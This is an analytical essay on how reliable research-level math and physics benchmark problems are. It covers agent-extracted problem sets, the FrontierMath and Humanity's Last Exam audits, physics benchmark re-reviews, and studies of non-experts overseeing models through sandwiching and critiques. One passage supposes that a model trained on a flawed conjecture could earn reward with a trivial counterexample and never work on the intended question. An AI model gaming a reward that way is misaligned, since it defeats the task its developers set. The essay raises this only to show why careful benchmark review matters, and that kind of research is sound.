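Mathematicians posed the original problems, and AI agents (language models that use tools such as web search over many steps) found and rewrote them. The problems come from 1,233 documents, including papers that list open problems, web pages, and sheets of questions that participants contributed at the end of workshops.

One agent, the Extractor, reads a document, copies each open problem word for word and drafts a standalone version. Another, the Refiner, rereads the source and adds missing definitions and assumptions. It also searches up to ten later papers for background and for signs that someone has solved the problem. The average statement grew from 290 characters to 1,192. Removing near-duplicates then cut the collection from 20,835 problems to 14,056.

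The rewriting can add context and questions that the extracted snippets lack. One snippet states only the assumption that the distance between two curves shrinks to zero as time runs backwards. The refined version describes the space that contains the curves and adds the question of whether they must move infinitely far apart as time runs forwards. GPT-5.5, which also powers the Extractor, judged 94% of 500 sampled statements self-contained after refinement, up from 67% before.

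Other gaps remain after refinement but are harder to notice. One question about random networks depends on two quantities defined only in its source. The refined statement attributes them to "the standard recursive process", which sounds like a definition but doesn't let a reader compute either one.

### What the doctoral students reviewed

Son and colleagues hired four doctoral students in mathematics who had not helped build the dataset. Each student received a pool of about 1,000 problems from their own field, chose those they felt familiar enough to review, and earned $26 per review.

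The students judged each statement as a specialist without the source paper would. They rated it on five criteria: whether it defines its notation, uses standard or explained terms, includes the assumptions that make it well-posed, sets a clear goal, and avoids references to missing figures or equations. The scale ran from 1 to 5, but the students used only 1, 3 and 5.

Of the 138 reviews that remained after resubmissions, 115 gave the top rating on all five points and four gave the lowest rating on at least one. Nineteen contained notes on errors or possible revisions. Son and colleagues classed five of these, or 3.6% of all reviews, as specific defects that could mislead or block a specialist:

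- One statement described a complex Lie group as a compact real one.
- One gave a characterisation that holds only under an unstated assumption, that the variety is affine.
- One presented two conditions as equivalent when they are not.
- One contained the instruction "or disprove" without the word "prove".
- One used a strict curvature condition where the reviewer wanted a weak one, and the choice affects whether the problem is already solved.

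Son and colleagues left the flagged statements uncorrected in the released dataset. The review therefore measured the dataset's quality but did not change the fault rate the agents left.

### What 138 reviews can establish

The students found five defects in 138 reviews, but the sample was not random, and nobody measured how many defects they missed. If the sample had been random and the students had caught every defect, these results would imply a true rate between about 1% and 8%, or from about 170 to nearly 1,200 defective statements in the dataset.

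Letting reviewers choose which statements to rate probably makes the statements look clearer than they are. A student who can't make sense of a statement is unlikely to pick it as familiar, so some unclear statements go unrated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 statements are unclear, and that a student finds 30% of the clear ones familiar enough to review but only 5% of the unclear ones. The student then chooses from 270 clear statements and 5 unclear ones, so under 2% of the statements appear to be unclear when the real share is 10%.

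Familiarity also helps, since a reviewer who knows the area is more likely to notice a false equivalence. Assigning problems at random and letting reviewers decline would keep this advantage. The share they declined would also indicate how much of the dataset is beyond the available reviewers.

The reviews cover the fields unevenly. A specialist in number theory and arithmetic geometry wrote 99 of them, but number theory makes up 5.7% of the dataset. None of the four students listed mathematical physics or combinatorics as a specialty, though these areas account for about 28% of the problems. The reviews also provide no measure of disagreement between reviewers. Two students reviewed problems with the same identifier, but their comments describe different questions.

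Even a perfect score on all five ratings would leave much unchecked. The students did not compare the rewritten problems with their sources, so a clearly written problem could still differ from the one the mathematician posed. They also did not verify whether problems were open. Most of the dataset has no reference answer to check, since the agents labelled 59% of the problems open and only 8% solved. Son and colleagues trained models on attempted solutions without filtering them for correctness. When two AI judges assessed 1,000 of these attempts, each rated about 4% of them correct.

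Reviewing every problem once, at $26 a review, would cost about $365,000 and would check only for clarity. Son and colleagues do not report how long the reviews took.

### 665 problems in differential geometry

Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, had models invent the problems. Their agent, built on GPT-5 and GPT-5.3, has a generator and an evaluator. The generator receives a research direction and writes a problem whose answer should be unknown, with an argument that the problem is good because it is insightful, links different fields or is simple to state. The evaluator checks for restated theorems, contradictions, undefined objects and weak arguments for the problem's value. The generator revises until the evaluator approves.

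This loop has two weak points. The evaluator has to decide whether the literature already contains an answer, but Chen and Jiang describe no literature search, so the decision apparently relies on what the model learned in training. And as in VeriMath's repair loop, a revision may pass the evaluator without improving the problem, here by giving a more persuasive argument for a dull problem.

Chen and Jiang ran the agent on 200 research directions and asked for five problems in each, but they report 665 problems instead of 1,000 and do not explain the difference. After human verification, they conclude that "many of these mathematical problems are unknown to experts" and have research value. They don't state who verified the problems, how many were examined, how many were unknown to experts, or how many failed, so readers cannot calculate a rejection rate or a detection rate.

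"Unknown to experts" could mean that the experts had never seen the question, did not know the answer, or had searched for the answer without finding it. A question that nobody has seen is easy to produce. For example, probably no one has ever asked for the remainder when 7 to the power 3⁵⁰ is divided by 10,007, but a computer can find it instantly. Whether an expert knows the answer depends on both the expert and the problem. A thorough but unsuccessful search is better evidence.

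One of the two example problems that Chen and Jiang print illustrates the difficulty. It concerns exotic spheres, which can be matched point for point with an ordinary sphere without tearing, but never smoothly. Cheeger and Gromoll proved that an endless space whose curvature is never negative has a compact core, called its soul. For example, the soul of an endless cylinder is a circle around it. In its final form, the problem is to determine whether an exotic sphere can be the soul of such a space and, if so, the smallest number of extra dimensions the space needs.

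Chen and Jiang write that, as far as they know, no one has studied the problem. But in 1974 Gromoll and Meyer constructed an exotic sphere with no negative curvature. Extending it along a straight line, as one extends a circle into a cylinder, produces a space with one extra dimension whose soul is the exotic sphere. So the answer to the final form of the problem is yes, and one extra dimension is enough. This construction does not answer another part of the problem, about twisted extensions.

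The problem also wrongly assumes that the soul must be the exotic sphere. An exotic sphere extended in enough directions is the same smooth space as an ordinary sphere extended in the same number of directions, and that space can have the ordinary sphere as its soul. A geometer who looked for faults in the problem would probably have found both, but one who was asked only whether it looked new might not have.

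Chen and Jiang call the problems in the collection "not so exciting" and note that the agent produced nothing like the Poincaré conjecture.

### Well-posed, unsolved and worth solving

There are three separate judgements to make about a problem: whether it is well-posed, whether someone has already solved it and whether it is worth solving. Someone who is good at one may be bad at another.

Deciding whether a problem is well-posed takes close reading and trying trivial cases. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, gave GPT models 200 conjectures that mathematicians had published in recent preprints. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 of them. Some of the counterexamples were trivial, such as a network with one point or a group with one element, and Jenne and colleagues suspect that the mathematicians had meant to exclude such cases. A new instance of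 the same model reviewed each counterexample, but experts did not verify them.

Expertise can make a missing condition harder to notice, because a specialist may fill it in automatically. If a developer trained a model on a conjecture with this fault, the model could earn the reward with a trivial counterexample and never work on the intended question.

Deciding whether a problem is already solved requires knowledge of the literature, where the answer may appear under another name. No search can fully prove that a problem is open, because a single overlooked reference could prove that it is solved. A website that tracks more than 1,000 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős listed 685 as open at the end of October 2025. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke describe how GPT-5 helped them find published solutions to ten problems that the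 site had not marked as solved.

Models can help with these searches, but their verdicts need checking. Jenne and colleagues began with conjectures that a small model had labelled open. A stronger model checked 2,261 of them and rejected 337 (15%). *Rebuilding a Field's Open-Problem Catalog from the Literature* (2026), which covers database and AI research, reports a hand audit of every case in which the system had decided that a paper solved or refuted a problem. None of the 34 supposed refutations disproved an open problem.

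In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) are more cautious with their collection of 12,151 research problems. They label 46% "unassessed" and warn that "open" only repeats the source's claim. They also built a benchmark of problems that people or AI systems had recently solved. On 40 of these, AI agents solved at most 7 without web access and up to 27 with it, nearly always after fetching the published solution. A problem wrongly labelled open would therefore mostly test a model's ability to search.

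Experts can reasonably disagree about whether a problem is worth solving, because the answer depends on what would matter to the field. A problem may have stayed open for decades because few people tried it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of known techniques. The benchmark therefore selects open Erdős problems that seem especially difficult and interesting, though the paper acknowledges a heavy bias towards topics favoured by Erdős and one of its authors. Ratings from many people can average out such preferences, and *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compares people's ratings of mathematics problems with those of models. However, few people are qualified to rate a question about exotic spheres.

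### Checking questions against the papers they came from

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) makes the human check easier by taking questions from papers that already contain the answers. For its benchmark ArXivMath, a model writes about 200 candidate questions each month from the abstracts of new preprints. Automatic filters discard questions that make no sense without the paper or that a model could guess from earlier work. They also exclude papers that mention using AI or whose authors have not published in the area before.

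A member of the team then reviews each remaining question with the paper at hand, and removes it if there is any doubt that it is well defined, non-trivial and interesting. The team reviews questions again after models attempt them, because the responses sometimes reveal an ambiguity. The reviewer doesn't need to solve the problem, but the reference answer is only as reliable as the preprint.

About 30 questions a month, or 15%, survive both the filters and the human reviewers, so this figure doesn't show how many the reviewers reject. They would reject a quarter of the questions they see if the filters passed 40, and four fifths if the filters passed 150. The answers to the surviving questions may still have been too easy to look up. Jenne and colleagues report that a check of 20 ArXivMath questions after an initial round of filtering found 30% potentially answerable from earlier work that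 the papers cited.

| | ResearchMath-14K | Differential geometry problems | ArXivMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 14,056 | 665 | About 30 a month |
| Problems that people examined | About 137 | Not published | All that pass the filters, number not published |
| Rejected by people | None removed | Not published | Not published separately |
| Reviewer hours | Not published | Not published | Not published |
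| Disagreement between reviewers | Not measured | Not published | Not published |

Dekoninck and colleagues give a clearer figure for Apex, a set of competition problems written by people. They selected problems that every tested model had failed. At a late stage they had 24, but after they verified the questions and solutions more thoroughly, 12 remained. They describe this work as very time-consuming, but again don't say how many hours it took.

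In *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026) likewise give no rejection rate for the "manual validation" of their answer keys. Their problems are well below research level, but they noticed that the generator wrote more flawed problems when they steered it towards its weakest topics.

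## Expert-checked mathematics and physics problems that failed a second review

People wrote the problems in FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and the leading physics benchmarks, and other experts checked the hardest ones before release. Later reviews found faults in a large share of the questions, including more than half of those in one benchmark. These cases show how much expert review misses when a reviewer may need hours or days to solve a problem, whereas the reviewers of MATH² needed a few lines of working. Reviewers would face the same task if a model wrote problems at this level.

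### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, built FrontierMath with more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. The answers are large numbers or complicated expressions that a program can compare with the reference answer. Reviewers checked that a solver would have less than a 1% chance of guessing each answer without doing the mathematics.

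Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch AI then commissioned second reviews of a random subsample, which found errors needing correction in about 1 problem in 20. Besiroglu et al. compared this rate to those of other major benchmarks, such as ImageNet, and promised more expert review and larger rewards for finding errors.

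A year later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) put the error rate estimated at release slightly higher, at 7%. By then Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but it assumed 10% to be safe. Models had solved 165 of 290 problems (57%) at least once across all the runs it had collected, and it guessed that unlimited repeated runs would raise that share to at most 70%. Subtracting the assumed 10% of faulty problems from the remaining 30% left about 20% that were sound but out of the models' reach.

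On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid, but people had not yet checked them. The corrected version came out on 12 June. It revised 135 of the 350 problems and dropped 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), so the review changed or removed 42% of the benchmark.

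These figures give a rough detection rate for the second reviews of 2024. If 42% of the problems were already faulty then, reviewers who found faults in 5% of their sample caught about one faulty problem in eight. Using the higher estimate of 7% and counting only the third of problems flagged as fatally wrong raises the rate to about one in five. The comparison is loose because the benchmark grew after the first estimate, and the corrections of 2026 may include small ones that a reviewer in 2024 would have let pass. Even with a generous allowance for these differences, the second expert review missed most of the faulty problems.

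The June revision also changes how the 2025 forecast can be interpreted. Models had never solved 125 of the 290 problems, and the revision changed or removed 128 of the 300 in the same tiers. The published counts do not show how many problems are in both groups. If the overlap is large, many of the problems that seemed too hard for models contained errors.

FrontierMath has four tiers of difficulty. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research mathematics.

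| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the review | 300 | 50 |
| Revised | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Revised or removed | 43% | 38% |
| Removed, as a share of faulty problems | 4% | 37% |

The review did not find faults more often in Tier 4, the hardest tier. That tier has only 50 problems, so a gap of five percentage points could easily be chance. The true fault rate in Tier 4 could also be higher than the rate the review found, because a wrong answer to a research problem is presumably harder to spot than one to an undergraduate problem.

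The gap in removals is much too large to be due to chance. Epoch AI gives the counts but doesn't explain them. Some hard problems may have been removed rather than repaired because no one available could establish the right answer after the author's own argument failed. Others may have turned out, once corrected, to be easy or to have no exact answer.

*The Epoch Brief* (2026), the Epoch AI newsletter that announced the corrected version, presents the new scores as a significant increase in mathematical ability. Part of any rise must come from the corrections, since models now get credit for correct answers that were previously marked wrong.

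### How a model's answer exposes a fault

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail how models helped mathematicians find errors in a smaller collection of problems. The collection has 100 research-level questions, which 49 mathematicians wrote in the spring of 2026, mostly at a three-day workshop. The submission site rejected any question that four or more of five leading models answered correctly.

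Contributors often revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after seeing the models' replies. After submitting an answer, they had to write out a full solution, which nobody used for grading. Its only purpose was to make them think the derivation through, and in several cases it revealed a mistake.

After the workshop, a language model reviewed every submission and flagged 16 possible mathematical issues. The organisers wrote to the authors, who revised 12 statements, mostly in minor ways, and three questions were removed from the benchmark. Stronger models then attempted the questions repeatedly, and authors corrected four more answers. In three cases they adopted GPT-5.5 Pro's answer, and in the fourth both the author and the model had been wrong.

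The model's answer here gives the author a second opinion for almost no effort. When it differs from the reference answer, the author knows which question to recheck and has another answer to test. The author still has to decide which answer is right, and the fourth correction shows that both may be wrong.

### Six physics benchmarks

The Yale-led audit of September 2026, by Ansari and colleagues, covers six physics benchmarks. It separates the model's mistakes from those of the grader and the benchmark, which makes it more informative than a corrected score alone. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics take their questions from exercises, examinations and similar material. Experts wrote new questions for CritPt, CMT-Benchmark (on the theory of solids and other condensed matter) and Humanity's Last Exam, whose physics questions Ansari and colleagues call HLE-Physics.

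For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, specialists reviewed every question in the set they took on. For the other four benchmarks, the group first had GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model, attempt 502 questions, with up to five attempts per question on some benchmarks and one on others. Physics doctoral students then reviewed the 250 questions for which the original grader had accepted none of the model's answers.

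On the three benchmarks with public sources, the reviewers traced 148 of 152 such cases to the benchmark or the grader, and the other four to the model. The table gives the results for all six benchmarks, with GPT-5.6 Sol's average score before and after the corrections.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
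| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 30 | Unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 21 of 56 reviewed | Unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

Some of the faults could be seen without expertise. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron was in flight and offers three options, but gives neither a distance nor a speed. An HLE-Physics question about the angles between four stars, as seen by two observers, asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). The reference answer was −√2. A cosine never exceeds 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, and a checker could have rejected the answer from its sign alone. The correct value is 2 − √2. The question's author had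 derived the right expression but made an arithmetic error in the last line.

Others are easier to forgive. One CritPt challenge asks for the lowest energy of a lattice of interacting spins, to three decimals, with the strength of each interaction set to 1. Physicists use two conventions for spins, and the values in one are half those in the other. Each interaction multiplies two spins, so the choice of convention changes the energy by a factor of four. The challenge does not say which one it uses. An author who always works with one convention would be unlikely to notice the omission, and so would a reviewer from the same field.

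The scores before and after are not always comparable, because the group repaired faulty questions in CritPt and CMT-Benchmark but dropped them from the other four. Dropping questions accounts for the whole rise on HLE-Physics, where GPT-5.6 Sol went from 47.3% of 202 questions (about 96 accepted answers) to 78.7% of 116 (about 91).

Dropping a faulty question is reasonable, since a miss on it isn't evidence about the model's ability, but the new score doesn't measure how the model would do on a corrected version. If the physicists had repaired the 86 questions instead, the score on all 202 could have been anywhere from about 45% to 88%. The upper part of that range is more likely because, as Ansari and colleagues note, the model had often solved the excluded questions correctly even though the reference answer was wrong.

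By contrast, the number of accepted answers itself rose on PHYBench, from about 27 to 79, and on PRISM-Physics, from 13 to 70. The main change there was a grader that could recognise two forms of the same expression as equivalent. CMT-Benchmark shows the effect of the repairs most clearly, because the group used one grader throughout and kept 49 of the 50 questions. Its 26-point gain therefore comes almost entirely from the repaired questions and answers.

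### CritPt in two steps

CritPt's rise from 32.3% to 87.5% is the most striking in the audit, and the repairs explain very little of it.

The first figure comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, and covers all 70 challenges. CritPt's reference answers are private, and its evaluation service returns only a total score, so Ansari and colleagues had specialists solve the challenges from scratch. Even with more than 30 auditors, they lacked the people or the expertise for 14 challenges, a fifth of the benchmark.

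On the remaining 56 challenges, with their statements unchanged, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against the specialists' answers, solving about 46. After the specialists repaired 19 challenges and dropped two, it scored 87.5%, solving about 47 of 54. The repairs and exclusions raised the score by about five percentage points, compared with fifty for the first step.

The first step changes both the set of questions and the evaluation, which includes the reference answers, the grader and the tools the model could use. The change in questions can explain only a small part of the difference. A score of 32.3% on 70 challenges is about 23 solved, and even if all of these were among the 56 that the specialists reviewed, the official score on those 56 would be only about 40%. The remaining difference of more than 40 points must come from the evaluation. Ansari and colleagues suspect the grader, because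 they had just seen two other graders reject equivalent expressions. Nobody outside the CritPt team can check this, because the official answers and the grades for individual challenges are not public.

The repairs had a small effect. Before any repair, the model solved 49 of the 56 challenges at least once in four attempts. Since 21 of the 56 had a defect, at least 14 of those it solved were defective. For these, it must have guessed the same missing convention as the specialist.

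The most serious reason to doubt the new reference answers is that specialists could use AI tools while they worked. Under the protocol, they were to outline their own approach before reading any supplied solution, and they were responsible for verifying whatever they submitted. But a specialist who checks a long calculation with a model's help may repeat the model's mistake. If GPT-5.6 Sol makes the same mistake, its answer will match the reference and be marked correct. Having a second specialist solve ten of the challenges without AI would show how much this matters.

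The result has some outside support. Ansari and colleagues cite a system card in which Anthropic, another AI developer, reports that it had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements. Anthropic's model then scored 88.4%. The two scores are close partly by luck, since the question set, the grader and the number of attempts all differed, but two separate teams found that a large share of the statements needed work.

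### How far the physicists agreed

Each question in CritPt and CMT-Benchmark had one reviewer. For the other four benchmarks, 196 of the 250 cases had two reviewers, who gave the same label 71% of the time. A third review settled the 56 cases where they disagreed.

Most of these disagreements do not affect the main result. In 34 of them, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the grader, so neither blamed the model. In the other 22, one reviewer thought the model had made the mistake. The final count has only 12 model errors, so the third review must have overturned that judgment in at least 10 of the 22. Even if all of those reversals were wrong, the model would be at fault in at most 34 of the 250 cases, or 14%.

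The two opinions were less independent than they look, because both reviewers saw a preliminary review written by an AI, along with the question, the reference answer and the response. If the AI review found fault with a sound question, both reviewers started from the same mistaken suggestion, and their agreement would overstate how reliable they are.

The reviewers also counted a case as a benchmark error if the question or reference answer had any defect, regardless of the response. A model that got the physics of an ambiguous question wrong therefore does not appear among the 12. A strict reader can find an unstated assumption in almost any physics problem, but nobody measured how often the reviewers marked sound questions as defective, which is the quantity f in the formula for the residual fault rate. Including some questions of known quality would have made it possible to estimate f.

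### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions from mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, collected them from specialists around the world. The organisers first tested each submission on several leading models, and experts then reviewed only the questions that the models failed.

This is a difficulty filter applied before the human check, and it raises the share of wrong reference answers among the questions that reach reviewers, as described for ImageNet. The reviewers then had to tell hard questions from ones with wrong answer keys across dozens of specialised fields.

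In July 2025, researchers at FutureHouse, an organisation that develops AI for science, estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts separately judged each item's question, answer and worked solution, several models attempted the item eight times, and internal reviewers made the final decision. Only 668 of the 2,500 questions passed unchanged.

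For questions that seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, models generated further candidates, and a final reviewer chose among them or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are still uncertain because the experts disagreed or lacked the knowledge or sources to settle the matter.

Some of the 1,143 revised questions had changes only to the worked solution, which plays no part in grading, so that figure overstates the number of faulty questions. The published scores can be used to estimate the share of text-only questions whose statement or answer changed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 points on those questions, from 14.4% to 52.5%, and by 9.95 points on all text-only questions. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up 9.95/38.04 of the total, or about 26%. The same calculation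 gives 26% for four of the other six models in the published results, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

About a quarter of the exam's text questions had a defect in the part used for scoring. Some of these defects were only garbled notation, but the uncertain questions, 28% of the exam, presumably include more wrong answers.

Some corrections are debatable. One problem involves a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The solver must find what share of the draft is accepted if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because a chip runs the two jobs with different routines and rounds numbers differently. The revised answer is exactly 1, as the algorithm implies on paper. Either could be right, depending on whether the problem is about the algorithm in theory or how it runs on a chip.

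The rise in scores is not independent proof that the revisions are correct either, because models helped propose the new answers, and one model's answer has a good chance of matching another's. Zhai and colleagues point out that models' reported confidence in their answers also rises, by between 2 and 11 points out of 100, once a defective statement has been repaired. This would be expected if the repairs removed real ambiguities, though a longer and more explicit statement might have the same effect.

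The two audits of HLE handled doubt very differently in physics, where they can be compared. Among the physics questions that did not pass the first stage, Zhai and colleagues' reviewers marked about two thirds of the statements as uncertain. The Yale group's reviewers had to assign each of their 98 cases to the benchmark, the grader or the model, and they assigned 86 to the benchmark. The Yale group may have had better physicists, but reviewers who can't mark a case as uncertain will also tend to class doubtful questions as faulty.

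### What an audit of failures leaves out

Reviewing only the questions a model failed saves a great deal of expert time, but it misses any faulty question for which the model happened to give the stored answer.

CMT-Benchmark gives an idea of how many faulty questions a review can miss if it covers only those a model fails, because specialists reviewed all 50 of its questions. They found 30 to be faulty. Before any corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol had matched the reference answer at least once in four attempts on 36 questions and never on the other 14. A review of only those 14 would have found at most 14 of the faulty questions and missed at least 16 that the model appeared to have solved.

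The HLE-Physics audit examined only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed. The model gave an accepted answer to 104 of the 202 questions, and no reviewer examined those. If they contained faults at the rate implied by CMT-Benchmark, 16 in 36, about 46 more questions would be defective. That figure is a guess from one small benchmark in one field, but the audit provides no data for a better one.

On the edited HLE questions, models had matched the original answers much less often, between 8% and 20% of the time. The admission rule probably explains this, since it kept out any faulty question whose answer the models of the time agreed with. An audit of failures would therefore miss fewer faults in HLE than in a benchmark without such a rule.

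Hidden faults come in two kinds, which affect the score differently. Often the problem statement omits a convention and the model assumes the one the author intended. The score is then about right, although a solver who assumed a different convention would unfairly be marked wrong. The worse kind is a wrong reference answer that matches the model's. The model then gets credit for a mistake, and training on the problem would reward it for repeating that mistake.

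The likelihood of the second kind depends on the form of the answer. A model can match a wrong answer by luck when there are four options, but it will almost never match a wrong twelve-digit number that way. So if a model matches a FrontierMath answer, either both are right or both result from the same mistake. Problem authors and models do sometimes make the same mistake, because both can take the same plausible but wrong shortcut. Stump and colleagues' last round of checking could not have caught a shared mistake, because authors re-examined only the questions that no model had solved.

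The HLE-Physics reviewers could have removed most of the problem by examining a random 30 of the 104 accepted questions as well as the 98 failures. This would have added less than a third to their work. If 6 of the 30 had been faulty, they could have estimated that about 21 of the 104 were faulty.

### Finding suspect questions from patterns of answers

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) use many models' answers to choose which questions to review. The idea comes from the design of school tests. If better students get a question wrong more often than weaker ones, the question is probably flawed.

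The method starts from an assumption that most benchmarks make silently, that a model's total score says all there is to say about its ability. If so, and if a model's successes on different questions are otherwise independent, the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty z correctly must have the form

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

This chance rises with θ for every question, so models that get one question right should also do better than the group average on any other. No question should correlate negatively with another question or with the total score, and one that does is suspect.

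Suppose 80 models take a test, and on one question 30 of the weaker 40 match the reference answer but only 10 of the stronger 40 do. The reference answer may contain a popular misconception that the stronger models avoid. In a real case from AIR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, a prompt in heavy slang asks for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" who runs a technology company. "Bird" means a woman, so the prompt invites a stereotype. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds did better than those that understood it.

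Truong and colleagues ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by their average correlation with the other questions and gave the 50 most suspect in each to reviewers, who included two licensed medical professionals and a native speaker of Thai. In the benchmark with the highest rate, the reviewers confirmed that 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. In GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, they found 16 faulty questions that another team had missed when cleaning the set. Many of the confirmed faults were in the grader. For one GSM8K question, it accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

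The 84% is the share of flagged questions that were faulty, not the detection rate. The earlier revision had marked 88 of the 997 GSM8K questions as faulty, and the 16 new ones bring the total to at least 104. A review of 50 questions could catch fewer than half of these even if every flag were correct. A negative correlation also does not prove that a question is faulty, because when a test draws on two unrelated skills, a good question can favour models that are weaker overall.

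The method can detect some faults that an audit of failures misses. If weak models match a wrong reference answer and strong models don't, the question stands out, even if the model an auditor would have used also matched the wrong answer. But if all the models make the same mistake, the question looks easy and the error goes undetected.

It has the opposite trouble with research-level problems. If every model fails a question, its results are all zeros, which have no correlation with anything. When FrontierMath appeared, none of the six models that Besiroglu and colleagues tested solved more than 2% of it, so nearly every problem would have had no pattern to analyse. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, including large ones. Running 60 models once on the 338 problems of the corrected FrontierMath would take more than 20,000 attempts, each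 of which may use up to a million tokens, the word fragments that models process.

None of their nine benchmarks is at research level, and they didn't test their attempt to automate part of the review at that level either. They used o1, an OpenAI model, to examine the first 100 GSM8K questions along with some responses and explain any fault it found. When o1 marked a question invalid, it was right 98% of the time. About 30 of the questions were faulty, but 93% of the faults came from the grader, so the model mostly had to recognize that two ways of writing a number mean the same thing.

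## Reviewers helped by model critiques and debate

The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath flagged far more faults than the experts' second reviews had found. A model can evidently help people catch more faults, at least when those people are mathematicians who can judge what it points out. A reviewer who can't judge a problem alone may not be able to judge the model's help either.

### Sandwiching

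If nobody knows the right answer, nobody can tell whether a reviewer with a model's help has reached it. In 2021 Cotra proposed sandwiching as a way to study such reviewers anyway. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts stand in for future reviewers whose work nobody will be able to check. They try to get reliable answers out of the model without consulting an expert or anything an expert has written. Once they are satisfied, experts judge the result.

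Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022, with published answer keys in place of the experts. Participants could only chat with the model, which was far weaker than today's models. One group answered 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. Another answered 100 questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

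| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts or untimed readers | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The participants did better than the model because they learned where it was weak. They came to trust it on single facts and distrust it on arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They also broke judgements they couldn't make into smaller ones they could. Some asked the model to define the terms in a question before asking for an answer, or asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question in a fresh conversation and looked for contradictions. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

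The voters' confidence was a poor guide to their mistakes. On 84 of the exam questions, the four voters together reached the highest possible confidence, and 81% of those answers were right. The remaining 16 or so made up most of the group's 22 wrong answers. On the stories, about 11 of the 14 wrong answers were among those the group was surest of. A developer who asked non-experts to send an expert only the problems they were unsure about would therefore have missed most of the errors.

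Unlike reviewers of new problems, the participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. This advantage may not have mattered much, as their accuracy rose by less than one percentage point on average between the first half of the questions and the second.

### Critiques

In a free conversation, the reviewer has to decide what to ask. A critique model instead reads a question and an answer and points to a specific flaw, and the reviewer decides whether the flaw is real.

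Confirming a flaw can be much easier than finding one because the critique shows the reviewer where to look. One task Saunders and colleagues used was sorting words alphabetically. Finding a mistake in a long list means reading all of it, but anyone can confirm at a glance that "evolve" should not come before "comes". *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives a programming example. A program should open only files in a directory called "/safedir", and it checks whether the file's path starts with that text. The critic's comment is that a directory with a similar name would pass. A reviewer who had overlooked this can see at once that "/safedir2" starts with "/safedir".

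Some critiques are harder to confirm. If a critic claims that a floor can be tiled in 2,412 ways rather than 2,356, the reviewer still has to count them. A confirmed flaw proves that an answer is wrong, but an answer can still be wrong when the critic finds no flaw.

Saunders and colleagues tested critiques on summaries, including deliberately misleading ones with a known flaw. Reviewers who saw eight critiques from a model found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for reviewers without help, and the two groups took about the same time. The gain is substantial, but it would improve a set of problems only slightly. If 40% of the candidate problems were faulty and reviewers rejected no sound ones, raising the detection rate from 27% to 45% would lower the share of faulty problems among those accepted from 33% to 27%.

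The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether the reviewers' other objections were valid. The share they judged valid was about the same with help (71%) as without (73%). But reviewers with help raised more objections, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

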